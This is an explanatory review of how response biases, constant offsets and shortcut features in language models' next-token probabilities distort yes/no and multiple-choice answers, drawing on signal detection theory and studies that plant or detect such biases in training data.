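# Biases in Language Model Next-Token Predictions and Their Effect on Forced-Choice Answers

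## How a next-token probability becomes a yes-or-no answer

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece of text, or token, that could come next. Chatbots write by picking one token after another. Researchers can also use these probabilities to answer a forced-choice question, which allows only a fixed set of answers, such as Yes/No or A/B/C/D. If the text ends with a question and a request to reply Yes or No, a researcher can compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word and record whichever is higher, without generating a reply.

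Those probabilities reflect both the question and tendencies learned in training. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) tested 12 openly available models on about 6,600 yes/no questions. The models leaned moderately towards "No", although half of the correct answers were "Yes". A response bias is a tendency towards one answer that does not depend on what the question asks.

Many tests of language models use forced choices. Exam-style benchmarks such as MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from 57 fields, score a model on the letter it chooses. Surveys of the values that models express often work the same way. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), for example, treats the probabilities of the answer letters as the model's distribution of opinion. Language models also judge the output of other models by choosing from a fixed list of labels. In *System Prompts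 Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) used a small model to sort about 2.4 million responses into six types of behaviour. They were studying whether models refuse dangerous requests, which is also a yes-or-no decision. Companies have recently begun to release "decision models", which only choose among options, such as whether a shop should refund or replace a damaged parcel. *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of these models from Fastino Labs, which appears on a public leaderboard that listed 300 models in November 2026.

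### From scores to a recorded answer

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The base model behind GLiDE has a vocabulary of about 248,000 tokens. After the network processes the prompt, its last layer produces a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A logit can be any positive or negative number, or zero, and only the differences between logits matter.

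A function with the name softmax turns logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.72) to the power of each logit, which makes every value positive, and then divides by the total, which makes the values sum to one. *JET* (2026) gives the standard formula, which in words is:

P(token) = exp(logit of the token) / sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary

Suppose a toy vocabulary has three tokens, with logits of 2 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 0 for "The". The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Researchers usually work with the logarithms of the probabilities, which here are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. Logarithms make very small probabilities easier to handle. They also keep the differences between logits, so "Yes" and "No" still differ by 1.0.

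A forced-choice test discards "The" and rescales the rest, so P(Yes) becomes 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) does the same with four options, applying the softmax to the logits of A, B, C and D alone and taking the highest-scoring option as the prediction. "Yes" with a leading space is a different token from "Yes" without one, so Bhatt and Ivanova add the two together before comparing them with the two forms of "No".

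The rescaling hides how much probability it discarded. If the toy vocabulary had a fourth token, "I", with a logit of 5, "Yes" and "No" would together hold only about 6% of the probability, because the model would most likely begin a sentence with "I". The rescaled P(Yes) would still be 0.73. *BanglaSocialBench* (2026) notes that its own restricted softmax ignores probability outside the choice set. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) guards against this problem by recording the combined probability of the two answer words and leaving a condition out of the statistical comparisons if that sum falls below 30%. *STEER-ME* (2025) instead describes a mixing rule that moves the result towards an even split as the valid options lose probability. In the toy case, that rule would change 0.73 to something very close to 0.50.

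### Evidence plus offset

For a yes/no question, the most convenient quantity is the log-odds, the logarithm of P(Yes)/P(No), which equals the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". A positive value means Yes is more likely, a negative value means No is more likely, and zero means they are equally likely. If the two probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, P(Yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−log-odds)).

Log-odds add up, which allows a simple model of a biased answer:

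log-odds = evidence + offset

The evidence is what a question's content contributes. It varies from question to question and may be incorrect. The offset is the same for every question in the test and is the simplest form of response bias.

Suppose the evidence for some question is +1.0. With no offset, P(Yes) is 0.73 and the recorded answer is Yes. Now give the model an offset of −1.5, a general lean towards "No". The log-odds fall to −0.5, P(Yes) falls to 0.38, and the recorded answer is No. Nothing about the question has changed. The same offset has quite different consequences elsewhere on the scale:

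| Evidence | P(Yes), no offset | P(Yes), offset −1.5 | Recorded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4.0 | 0.98 | 0.92 | Yes in both cases |
| +1.0 | 0.73 | 0.38 | Yes becomes No |
| +0.2 | 0.55 | 0.21 | Yes becomes No |
| −1.0 | 0.27 | 0.08 | No in both cases |
| −4.0 | 0.02 | 0.004 | No in both cases |

The offset changes the answer only on questions where the evidence is between 0 and +1.5. It therefore has little effect on a test where the model's evidence is strong on most questions, but it can determine the result of the whole test if nearly all of the evidence is weak.

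*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) describes an extreme case. The researchers asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. Half of the conclusions were valid, and the model answered YES every time, so it scored exactly 50%. Yet in a randomly chosen pair of one valid and one invalid conclusion, the valid one had the higher log-odds about 89% of the time. This difference never changed the answer because all of the log-odds were above the cutoff of zero, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above it. When the researchers moved the cutoff to a fitted value of about 2.9, which is equivalent to subtracting an offset, accuracy rose to 81% on types of argument not used in the fitting.

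It is less certain how common such cases are. Villuri and colleagues used synthetic tasks in English and models of up to 8 billion parameters, and the 4-billion-parameter version of the same model did not have this problem, with 46.5% of its log-odds positive, close to the correct half. The direction also varies, since this offset favoured Yes and the one Bhatt and Ivanova report favours No.

For a finished assistant, the assumption that an offset is the same for every question is an approximation, and sometimes a rough one. In Laubrock's study, six pairs of models judged whether German texts came from a human or an AI. Each pair consisted of a base model (fresh from its first, general training) and the finished version after post-training (the later stages that make it an assistant). The prompt stated that either 20% or 80% of the texts were AI-written. For an ideal reasoner who takes that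 figure at face value, going from 20% to 80% should add ln 16, or 2.77, to the log-odds that each text is AI-written. The base models shifted by only 0.18 to 1.40, but each shifted by nearly the same amount on every text, as a constant offset requires. Five of the six finished models shifted by 3.67 to 10.93, and the size of the shift varied considerably between texts, partly because their log-odds were more spread out in general.

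You can't tell from a single answer how much of the log-odds comes from the evidence and how much from the offset. Log-odds of −0.5 could be evidence of +1.0 with an offset of −1.5, or evidence of −0.5 with no offset. Separating the two takes many questions with known answers.

### Telling true from false, and being ready to say Yes

Psychologists faced the same problem decades ago in perception experiments. A listener who reports hearing a faint tone on most trials may hear well or may just tend to say yes. Signal detection theory separates these two possibilities. Sensitivity is how well the listener distinguishes trials with a tone from trials without one. The criterion is how much evidence the listener requires before saying yes.

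Sensitivity and the criterion are both calculated from two proportions. The hit rate H is the share of Yes answers when Yes is correct, and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of Yes answers when No is correct. Sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(FA) and the criterion is c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)], where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the bell curve. A positive c means a bias toward No. If one model has H = 0.50 and FA = 0.16, and another has H = 0.84 and FA = 0.50, both score 67% on a question set where Yes and No are correct equally often. Both also have a d′ of about 1.0, but their criteria are +0.5 and −0.5. Accuracy alone doesn't show that the first model answers Yes far too rarely and the second far too often.

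In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared two models on When2Call, a benchmark that tests models on when to use an external software tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had similar balanced accuracies (0.65 and 0.64), but Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples.

Dong and colleagues wrote their own yes/no test about physical situations, such as whether to run a humidifier in a very dry room, and used a rule to compute how much each action would help. They then modelled the share of Yes answers as a logistic curve, P(Yes) = σ(a(ΔU − τ)), where ΔU is the computed benefit, a is the sensitivity, τ is the criterion, and σ is the same function that turns log-odds into a probability. The input to σ is therefore the evidence, aΔU, plus an offset of −aτ. Of the 21 models whose criterion the researchers could estimate well,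 18 answered Yes less often than the rule warranted. The curve is only a rough summary, because the models responded to whether an action helped but hardly at all to how much it helped.

In safety testing, a model that refuses a larger share of dangerous requests after its operator rewrites the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's message) may have become better at spotting danger (a change in sensitivity) or more inclined to refuse any request (a change in criterion). Gupta and Tanwisuth compared eight kinds of system prompt across 13 models. The kind of prompt affected the criterion much more than sensitivity (0.29 against 0.08 on a standard measure of explained variance), and all 13 models refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusal than under prompts that stressed answering. The evidence comes mostly from the ten open models, which were each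 tested on 850 requests; the three commercial models were tested on about 30.

Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a chatbot picks its words, divides every logit by the same number. This scales the whole log-odds, both evidence and offset, so unlike moving the criterion, it cannot turn a Yes into a No when the tester records the more probable answer. When the model writes freely, temperature can also change which answer it produces. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, ran three models through 168,000 trials at seven temperatures and found that sensitivity and criterion changed together.

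### Shortcuts

An offset shifts the log-odds of every question by the same amount, so it cannot change their order or explain why a model gives true statements lower log-odds than false ones. Laubrock observed such reversals. One finished model, Qwen3 8B, leaned more towards "AI" for human-written newspaper text than for AI-written text, with a d′ of −1.01. Something in the texts must have shifted the log-odds in the wrong direction.

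Shortcuts are commonly suspected of biasing a model's answers. A shortcut is a feature the model relies on that predicted the right output in training but is not part of the task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) instead defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail when conditions change. One of its examples is an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them and misses a cow on a beach. Shortcuts arise from spurious correlations. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses that term for an association in the training data between the correct label and an inessential attribute that does not hold in other examples. Such a correlation becomes a shortcut only if the trained model relies on it.

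A well-documented case in language is natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. To build the training sets, researchers showed paid workers a sentence and asked them to write one new sentence of each kind. The quickest way to write a contradiction is to add a negation. Given a sentence about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks". In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple word-counting classifier on the second sentences alone. The classifier could not do the task without the first sentences, but it still found the right label for 67% of the SNLI dataset, where always guessing the most common label would have scored 34%, and for about 53% of MultiNLI, against 35%.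 Words such as "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" strongly indicated contradiction.

That result shows that the data contained clues, but not that full models used them. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into easy examples, which the word-counting classifier got right, and hard examples, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. Some of the hard examples may be hard for other reasons, but a gap this large is consistent with heavy reliance on the clues. The clues come from large imbalances in the data. In the version of MultiNLI that *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) uses, only 1,521 of 206,175 training examples combine a negation word with a second sentence that follows from the first. Training on such data does little to teach a model that a sentence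 with "never" in it can be a valid conclusion.

In the arithmetic of the answer token, a shortcut is one more term in the sum:

log-odds = evidence + shortcut (only if the feature is present) + offset

Suppose a model has no constant offset but has learned to associate "not" with rejection, which lowers its log-odds of answering Yes by 1.5. Asked whether it is true that a museum is not open on Mondays, with evidence of +1.0, it ends up at −0.5 and answers No. The earlier example gave the same result, but there the cause was a constant lean towards No. Rewording the question can distinguish the two causes. If the question asks whether the museum is closed on Mondays, the association with "not" no longer applies and the log-odds return to +1.0. With a constant offset, they would stay at −0.5 and the answer would still be No.

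In their survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, Song, Li and colleagues (2024) similarly distinguish a preference for certain label names, whatever the prompt, from a reliance on features such as negation words or word overlap. Both can come from training data, and both affect the same two logits, so whether a tester can tell them apart depends on the design of the question set. If every question contains "not", the shortcut adds the same −1.5 each time and is indistinguishable from an offset. If "not" appears mainly in questions whose correct answer is No, the shortcut raises the score and makes the model seem better at the task than it is.

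## Testing whether a shortcut came from the training data

When a model answers No to every question that contains "not", its training data is the most obvious explanation, but the answers alone cannot confirm it. The weakest evidence is a matching pattern in the data, such as a surplus of negations among statements labelled false. Changing the suspected feature in the prompt is a stronger test, because it shows whether the answer depends on that feature, though not where the dependence came from. To test the source, researchers add the pattern to a training set, train a model on it and check whether the bias appears. If it does, such data can produce the bias, but another model with the same bias may have acquired it in some other way.

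### Counting patterns in the training data

Researchers often guess, rather than measure, whether a shortcut came from the training data. For example, *First Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Flowchart Comprehension for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) lists an excess of "Yes" in the training data as one possible reason some models favour "Yes", along with overfitting and the settings of the training algorithm.

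*Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) examines a bias in how models recall facts about people. Its hypothesis is that most training text has the form "[name] is [description]" rather than the reverse. To test this, the researchers sampled 16,400 articles from the English Wikipedia, extracted 101,584 sentences containing a person's name, and had a language model check whether the name was the subject. The name was the subject in 76.9% of the valid sentences. The researchers believe this imbalance causes the bias, but concede that measuring the link strictly would take the full pretraining corpus or a model trained from scratch. The count alone can't establish causation, because it would be the same if the imbalance had no effect on models.

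Full training corpora are available for only a few models, so researchers often use the OLMo series from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) compares how often the names of people and things occur in Dolma, a corpus built for OLMo, with the one-word answers of OLMo 2 models. It attributes an asymmetry in the models' answers about logically equivalent facts to those frequencies. A correlation with the model's own corpus is better evidence than a correlation with a sample of Wikipedia, but common names also differ from rare names in ways other than frequency.

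*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) describes several pitfalls of exact counts. The researchers searched for phrases in two corpora, the Pile (about 383 billion tokens) and Dolma 1.7 (about 2.6 trillion). They had to look up each phrase with and without a capital letter, and with both straight and curly apostrophes. Dolma 1.7 is not exactly the mixture OLMo 2 was trained on, so the rates for OLMo 2 are approximate. A later training stage uses pairs of preferred and rejected replies, and the researchers counted both halves together. Their figure therefore shows that a phrase occurs in the data, but not that training rewarded it.

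Nobody appears to have published a study linking the frequencies of "Yes" and "No" in pretraining data to a model's answers to yes/no questions. A pull towards frequent words is usually called common-token bias. In a simple version of the hypothesis, the model copies the frequencies, so a corpus with twice as many "No" answers as "Yes" answers would give it an offset of −ln 2, or about −0.7. Raw word counts would be a poor guide because "No" also begins phrases such as "No one knows". The relevant number is how often each word follows a yes/no question in a similar format.

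Such a study would also have to explain why some models are strongly biased towards Yes and others strongly towards No, as *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found. General English usage is the same for all of them, so it cannot be the whole explanation. The difference could come from the choice of corpus, from later training stages or from how each model handles the wording of the test.

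### Changing the suspected feature in the prompt

The crudest change is to delete the question. In *Understanding Prior Bias and Choice Paralysis in Transformer-based Language Representation Models*, Shen and Kejriwal (2022) took four commonsense tests and gave only the answer options to a system based on RoBERTa, an early language model. Without a question, an unbiased system should choose at random, but this one had significant preferences. Something in the options influenced its choices, but this test can't identify what.

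A more specific test came out of research on surveys. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, a yearly survey by the US Census Bureau, to 43 models with between 110 million and 175 billion parameters. They repeated each question with its answers in different orders, while the letters stayed in alphabetical order. They then calculated:

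A-bias = average P(A) − 1/k

where k is the number of options. Over all the orders, every answer appears under A equally often, so an unbiased model scores zero. A model that gives A an average probability of 0.8 on a two-option question has an A-bias of 0.3.

All the models had substantial A-bias. It was strongest in models with fewer than a few billion parameters, and training a model to follow instructions made little difference. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over the answer orders, which cancels the letter bias, the base models gave nearly equal probability to every answer on every survey question. The differences between these models had come mostly from the answers' labels and order. For example, reversing the two answers to the question about sex could make GPT-2 appear to represent a population with too many women instead of too many men. GPT-4 came closest to the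 census, but its averaged answers were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

In this first test, A was always at the top of the list, so a preference for A could have been a preference for the first option. The researchers therefore ran further tests on five families of open models, shuffling letters and positions independently. Preferences for a letter were more common than preferences for a position, and in small models they were also stronger.

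The researchers suspected that small models favoured A because "A" is a common first word in English sentences. A small model that has not mastered the multiple-choice format might be starting a sentence after "Answer:". "I" starts sentences even more often, so if this explanation was right, a model offered both letters should prefer I. When the researchers replaced the label B with I, the small models switched from favouring A to favouring I.

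This is good evidence because the hypothesis led to a specific prediction that could have failed. But the researchers did not change the training data, and "I" differs from "B" in more than how often it starts sentences. For instance, "I" is a whole word and is very common everywhere. The test also explains little about larger models, which still had some A-bias. In another round, the researchers used labels such as R, S, N and L, which have similar frequencies in English. With that cue removed, bias toward particular letters became somewhat less common, but the models relied substantially more on the position of the answers.

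No one seems to have repeated the swap of B for I on later models. The nearest results come from other label changes, and they don't all fit the original explanation. *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested models that answer questions about images. One of them, LLaVA-v1.5-13B, favoured A whether the labels ran from A to D or from D to A, and it favoured 1 in both directions when the labels were numbers. Few English sentences begin with "1", so this preference probably has more to do with 1 and A coming first in familiar series. *ABCD* (2026) marked every option with the same symbol and suggests that "X" may add a bias because people often use it for wrong answers.

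### Finding shortcuts that nobody suspected

The test with "I" started from a guess about one letter. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the guessing and then combines counts with changes to the text. Ravuru and Srivastava tried it on BERT and RoBERTa, two small models they trained as classifiers on MultiNLI, the inference dataset with the negation clues.

The procedure starts from 5,000 examples, balanced across the three labels. A language model reads them in small batches, without the labels, and proposes surface patterns. For each pattern, it writes a one-line computer rule that returns true or false for any text. One such rule returns true if the second sentence contains "never", "no", "not", "none", "nothing" or a contraction such as "don't". The language model proposed 625 candidates, and 172 remained after the software removed faulty rules and duplicates.

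Statistical tests then cut the list to ten rules. These tests use the odds ratio, which compares the odds that a rule is true for one label with the odds for the others. The negation rule is true for 31.6% of contradictions (odds of 0.46) and about 14% of other pairs (odds of 0.16), so its odds ratio is 2.86. The logarithm of that ratio is 1.05, so in this dataset a negation word adds about one to the log-odds of contradiction. A rule stays on the list only if its association with a label is statistically significant in one part of the data and again in a part held back for checking.

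So far the procedure has examined only the data. To find out whether a classifier uses a rule, it first tests the classifier on examples where the cue is misleading, such as sentence pairs that contain a negation word but are not contradictions. If the classifier predicts contradiction more often on these pairs than on pairs without the cue, the rule goes on to the main test. GPT-4o makes a small edit that removes the pattern but keeps the logical relation between the sentences. The procedure reapplies the rule to confirm that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. In a manual check of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label. The rule counts as a shortcut if the edits lower the classifier's probability for the associated label significantly and by more than a set minimum.

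BERT relied on nine of the ten rules and RoBERTa on six. Half of the list is enough to show that the odds ratio predicted this badly:

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Mean change after edit (percentage points) | Shortcut in BERT | Shortcut in RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Follows | 3.49 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | Neither | 3.26 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
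| Negation word in second sentence | Contradicts | 2.86 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradicts | 8.05 | −10.1 | Yes | No |
| "Always" or "every", then "never" or "no" | Contradicts | 10.01 | −7.4 | No | No |

Ravuru and Srivastava conclude from the last row that a model does not necessarily exploit a strong association in the data. This is sound in general, and the differences between BERT and RoBERTa support it, since both learned from the same data. The last row is weaker evidence because the pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, and the sample may have been too small to detect a real effect. The average change of −7.4 points is well above the minimum, so the rule presumably failed because the result was not statistically significant.

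Sentiment gave a different result. On two collections of film reviews, the statistical tests selected lists of words such as "terrible" and "superb". Five of these rules were common enough to test on one collection and eight on the other, and none passed. Ravuru and Srivastava regard this as the correct outcome, because a sentiment classifier should respond to such words. But the edits had to preserve each review's verdict, so a review that lost "terrible" had to stay negative in some other way. Because a competent classifier would still call that review negative, the result doesn't mean that the classifier ignores these words.

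The edits also limit how precisely the method can attribute an effect to a single pattern. When several rules apply to a text, GPT-4o removes all of their patterns together, so the measured change is an upper limit on the effect of each. On a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, edits that removed words for race, religion or sexual orientation lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 43 to 52 percentage points. Some of that drop may come from insults removed in the same edits. The method also misses anything that a one-line rule cannot express, such as a topic or a writing style. Its discovery stages work on other material, including preference data, but the tests of whether a model relies on a pattern covered only small classifiers, not chatbots.

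### Planting a pattern in the training data

The simplest shortcut to plant in training data is an uneven answer key. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on MMLU questions after altering the options so that C was correct about 75% of the time. In the test set, each letter was correct equally often. If the other three letters shared the remaining 25% evenly, C was nine times as likely to be correct in training as any one of them. A model that learned this ratio exactly would add ln 9, or about 2.2, to the log-odds of C against each other letter.

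The effect is clearest in the model's mistakes. An unbiased model would choose C in about 25% of its wrong answers. The share was roughly 30% after training on balanced data and about 70% after training on the altered data. Accuracy fell only slightly, as expected, because an offset changes few answers when most of the evidence is strong. A tester who looked only at accuracy could easily have missed the bias.

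Zhang and colleagues studied COCONUT, a training method in which a model does its intermediate reasoning in internal vectors instead of words, and they interpret the result as a weakness of that method. But both models in this comparison used COCONUT and differed in their training data, so the experiment is better evidence about answer keys than about COCONUT.

A more informative cue can do much more damage. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues used open-ended questions, each preceded by a passage that was full of information related to the correct answer but did not state it. A model trained with these passages learned to rely largely on them instead of doing the task. It scored nearly 100% when the passage pointed to the correct answer, 13% without a passage, and almost 0% when the passage pointed to a wrong answer. A model trained without the passages stayed slightly above 60%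 in all three conditions.

The range of answer letters in the training questions is apparently enough to change a model's label bias, even when the answer key is balanced. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) describes training Qwen and Llama models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, on questions with either two or ten options. The researchers then tested the models on ten-option questions on which every letter from A to J was correct equally often. Models trained on two options chose A and B too often, models trained on ten chose almost evenly, and the original models fell in between.

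These experiments planted a preference among answers, but a shortcut in the narrower sense relies on a feature of the input. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) inserted a single date at a random place in the training texts of one class. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. The base model assigned 14,003 of 25,000 test texts to class 0. The fine-tuned model assigned 24,686 to class 0 when the date had marked that class in training, and 512 when the date had marked class 1.

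The date was in every test text, and in training it had identified the class perfectly. The counts therefore show how completely one token can control a classifier under ideal conditions, not how often this happens with natural data. Tests that use only clean texts might not reveal such a shortcut. In an experiment with one small model, Mateos Salles and colleagues placed the token in half of the samples and varied the number of extra weights. With more extra weights, accuracy rose sharply on texts that contained the token but stayed roughly level on clean texts.

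### Sentence patterns and subject areas

A stray date is easy to recognise as irrelevant. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, planted a subtler cue, a link between the grammar of a sentence and its subject area. They took facts from a dataset based on Wikipedia, such as which country a city is in or who directed a film. Each type of fact received its own sentence pattern, which they defined as a sequence of parts of speech. The wording always stated only that two things were related. A fact about a country might read "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France", while facts about genre used a different construction. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 such examples and then asked them to complete facts with five variants of each prompt:

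- **Exact:** the wording used in training.
- **Synonym:** the same pattern, with words of similar meaning.
- **Antonym:** the same pattern, with words of opposite meaning.
- **Disfluent:** the same sequence of parts of speech, filled with random words.
- **Paraphrase:** the same meaning in a different pattern.

They ran every variant twice. The in-domain version used the pattern that belonged to that type of fact, and the cross-domain version borrowed a pattern from another type, for example a genre pattern for a fact about a country. The instruction-tuned 13-billion-parameter model gave the correct completion at these rates:

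| Variant | In-domain | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonym | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonym | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Disfluent | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The model's accuracy fell by more than half when the pattern came from another type of fact, although the facts were the same. Synonyms and antonyms both scored 0.93, so reversing the meaning of the sentence did not reduce accuracy. The smaller models had similar exact scores, at 0.92 to 0.93 in-domain and 0.42 to 0.51 cross-domain. A larger model handled in-domain paraphrases better (0.84, against 0.53 for the smallest) but was no less dependent on the pattern.

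The low score on disfluent prompts doesn't fully fit this reading. These prompts keep the sequence of parts of speech, so a model that relied on grammar alone should have done well on them. Under Shaib and colleagues' own criteria, a model using this kind of shortcut should do well on them too. The model evidently also needed reasonably fluent wording, so it may have learned something closer to a style of phrasing than a grammatical pattern.

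The planted link was also unusually strong. The wording stated only that two things were related, so the sentence pattern was the model's main clue to which fact to give. A model that produces a genre when it sees the genre pattern is doing what it was trained to do. The experiment shows that a model can tie a sentence pattern to a subject area so firmly that the meaning of the words hardly matters, but natural data would rarely contain so few other clues.

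To look for the effect in released models, Shaib and colleagues used FlanV2, a collection of training data in which a fixed set of templates turns existing datasets into instructions. They tested OLMo-2-7B, Llama-4-Maverick, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, all of which newer models have since replaced. On a task that asks for the sentiment of tweets, the scores for synonym prompts were:

| Model | In-domain | Cross-domain |
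|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Shaib and colleagues acknowledge that only OLMo-2 is known to have trained on these datasets, which makes the results for the other models speculative. They also could not tell which templates each model had seen in training with which inputs, so they counted a template as in-domain for an input if the model answered correctly with it, and as cross-domain if it did not. A synonym version of a prompt that has already failed is likely to fail again, whatever the reason, so this way of dividing the prompts causes some of the drop. The results for released models are therefore much weaker evidence than the planted experiment.

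### Tracing a bias to a stage of training

Few researchers can afford to train a large model from scratch, but they can keep a pretrained model and change the data used in later training. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) uses this approach to study cognitive biases, departures from rational choice like those psychologists find in people. The researchers fine-tune different pretrained models on the same sets of instructions. Models that share instruction data should develop similar biases if the data causes them, while each model's biases should stay much the same across datasets if pretraining does. The researchers conclude that the biases originate in pretraining and that fine-tuning modifies them to a lesser degree. That finding may not apply to a preference for a letter or for "No", since the experiment with two-option questions shows that later training can change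 label bias considerably.

Fully open models allow a finer search. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) studies a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 whose pretrained base, fine-tuning data and training procedure are public, so the researchers can attribute a bias to a stage of training and inspect the examples associated with it. They used 4,442 groups of open-ended prompts and avoided multiple choice because they would have had to invent the options. Someone would still have to do the equivalent work for forced-choice answers, where the options are part of the problem.

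### Why training picks up simple shortcuts first

The planted experiments show that models learn shortcuts even when they could learn the task. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove why this happens in a simple case. Each example is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The correct label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are equal. This rule is called XOR, and neither number alone gives any information about the label. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. The remaining numbers are noise.

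A small two-layer network learns from these examples by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a small batch of data. At first, the updates to the shortcut's weight are proportional to ½ − λ, because the third number predicts the label by itself. The true rule requires combining two numbers, and its initial updates are smaller by a factor of roughly √d. Both then grow exponentially, but the shortcut has a large head start.

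Gradient descent learns from errors, so once the shortcut gives the right label for most examples, those examples teach the network almost nothing more. The stronger the shortcut becomes, the more slowly the network learns the true rule. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if exceptions are rare enough (λ must be much smaller than 1/log d), the network ends up relying on the shortcut even after as much training as it would have needed to learn XOR without the shortcut. As d grows, its accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut is right and 0% where it is wrong.

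When exceptions are more common, the outcome is less bleak, though here LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations and a simplified calculation for a single neuron instead of a full proof. In that calculation, a network that knows only the shortcut settles at log-odds of ln((1 − λ)/λ), which is exactly what the shortcut is worth as evidence. With 10% exceptions, that is 2.2. The exceptions continue to produce errors, and from these the network learns the true rule at a rate of

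2λ(1 − λ) × ln((1 − λ)/λ)

The rate is about 0.40 with 10% exceptions and 0.09 with 1%, so the true rule takes more than four times as long to catch up with 1% exceptions. In the simulations with enough exceptions, some neurons eventually learned XOR while others kept the shortcut, so the network still had the shortcut after it learned the task.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) reaches a similar theoretical result for early training, provided that the shortcut is common in the data and a stronger signal than the real feature. Neither analysis covers large language models, which already have many useful features when fine-tuning begins. Those features may be why RoBERTa, which was pretrained more thoroughly than BERT, did not rely on three of the patterns that BERT relied on. A constant bias towards one answer is simpler than a shortcut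 because it doesn't depend on the input, so it should be at least as easy to learn, but LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof does not address it.

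## Choosing what to read as the model's answer

The log-odds of Yes and No describe only the next token, but a chatbot replies in sentences, and its first token may not be its answer. A tester therefore has to choose a readout, the rule that turns a model's output into a recorded answer. The readout that needs the least compute compares first-token probabilities, as in the earlier examples. The tester can also let the model write its answer, then either extract it with a fixed rule, such as taking the first word, or have a second model, usually called a judge, determine what the whole sentence asserts. Another option is to ask for a decision in free text, without offering Yes, No or letters, and have a second model transcribe it as one of the possible outcomes.

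### First-token probabilities

A base model continues text instead of following instructions, so its written answers are often hard to interpret. Comparing the probabilities it assigns to the answer options is a sensible way to test it. The comparison takes a single pass through the network and shows how close the decision was. Researchers kept using the method for chatbots, where it proved less reliable.

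In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) asked six chatbots 414 survey questions about public issues, ten times each with the options in different orders. They used a trained classifier to identify the option each model chose in its written reply, then compared that choice with the most probable option letter. The two differed for 66.2% of answers from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 13.3% from the 70-billion-parameter version.

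The model was often about to write a conversational opening such as "Sure", so ranking the letters compared tokens it was unlikely to produce. In other cases the model refused to answer. The smallest Llama 2 declined about half of the survey questions, but ranking the letters still gave an answer to each one. An instruction to start with a single letter reduced the disagreement between the top-ranked letter and the written answer for five of the six models, but did not eliminate it. Showing the format with an example worked less well for most of them. After an example that ended in "Answer: C", C was the most probable letter for the largest Llama 2 about 85% of the time, up from 32% with the plain instruction, while its written answers varied more.

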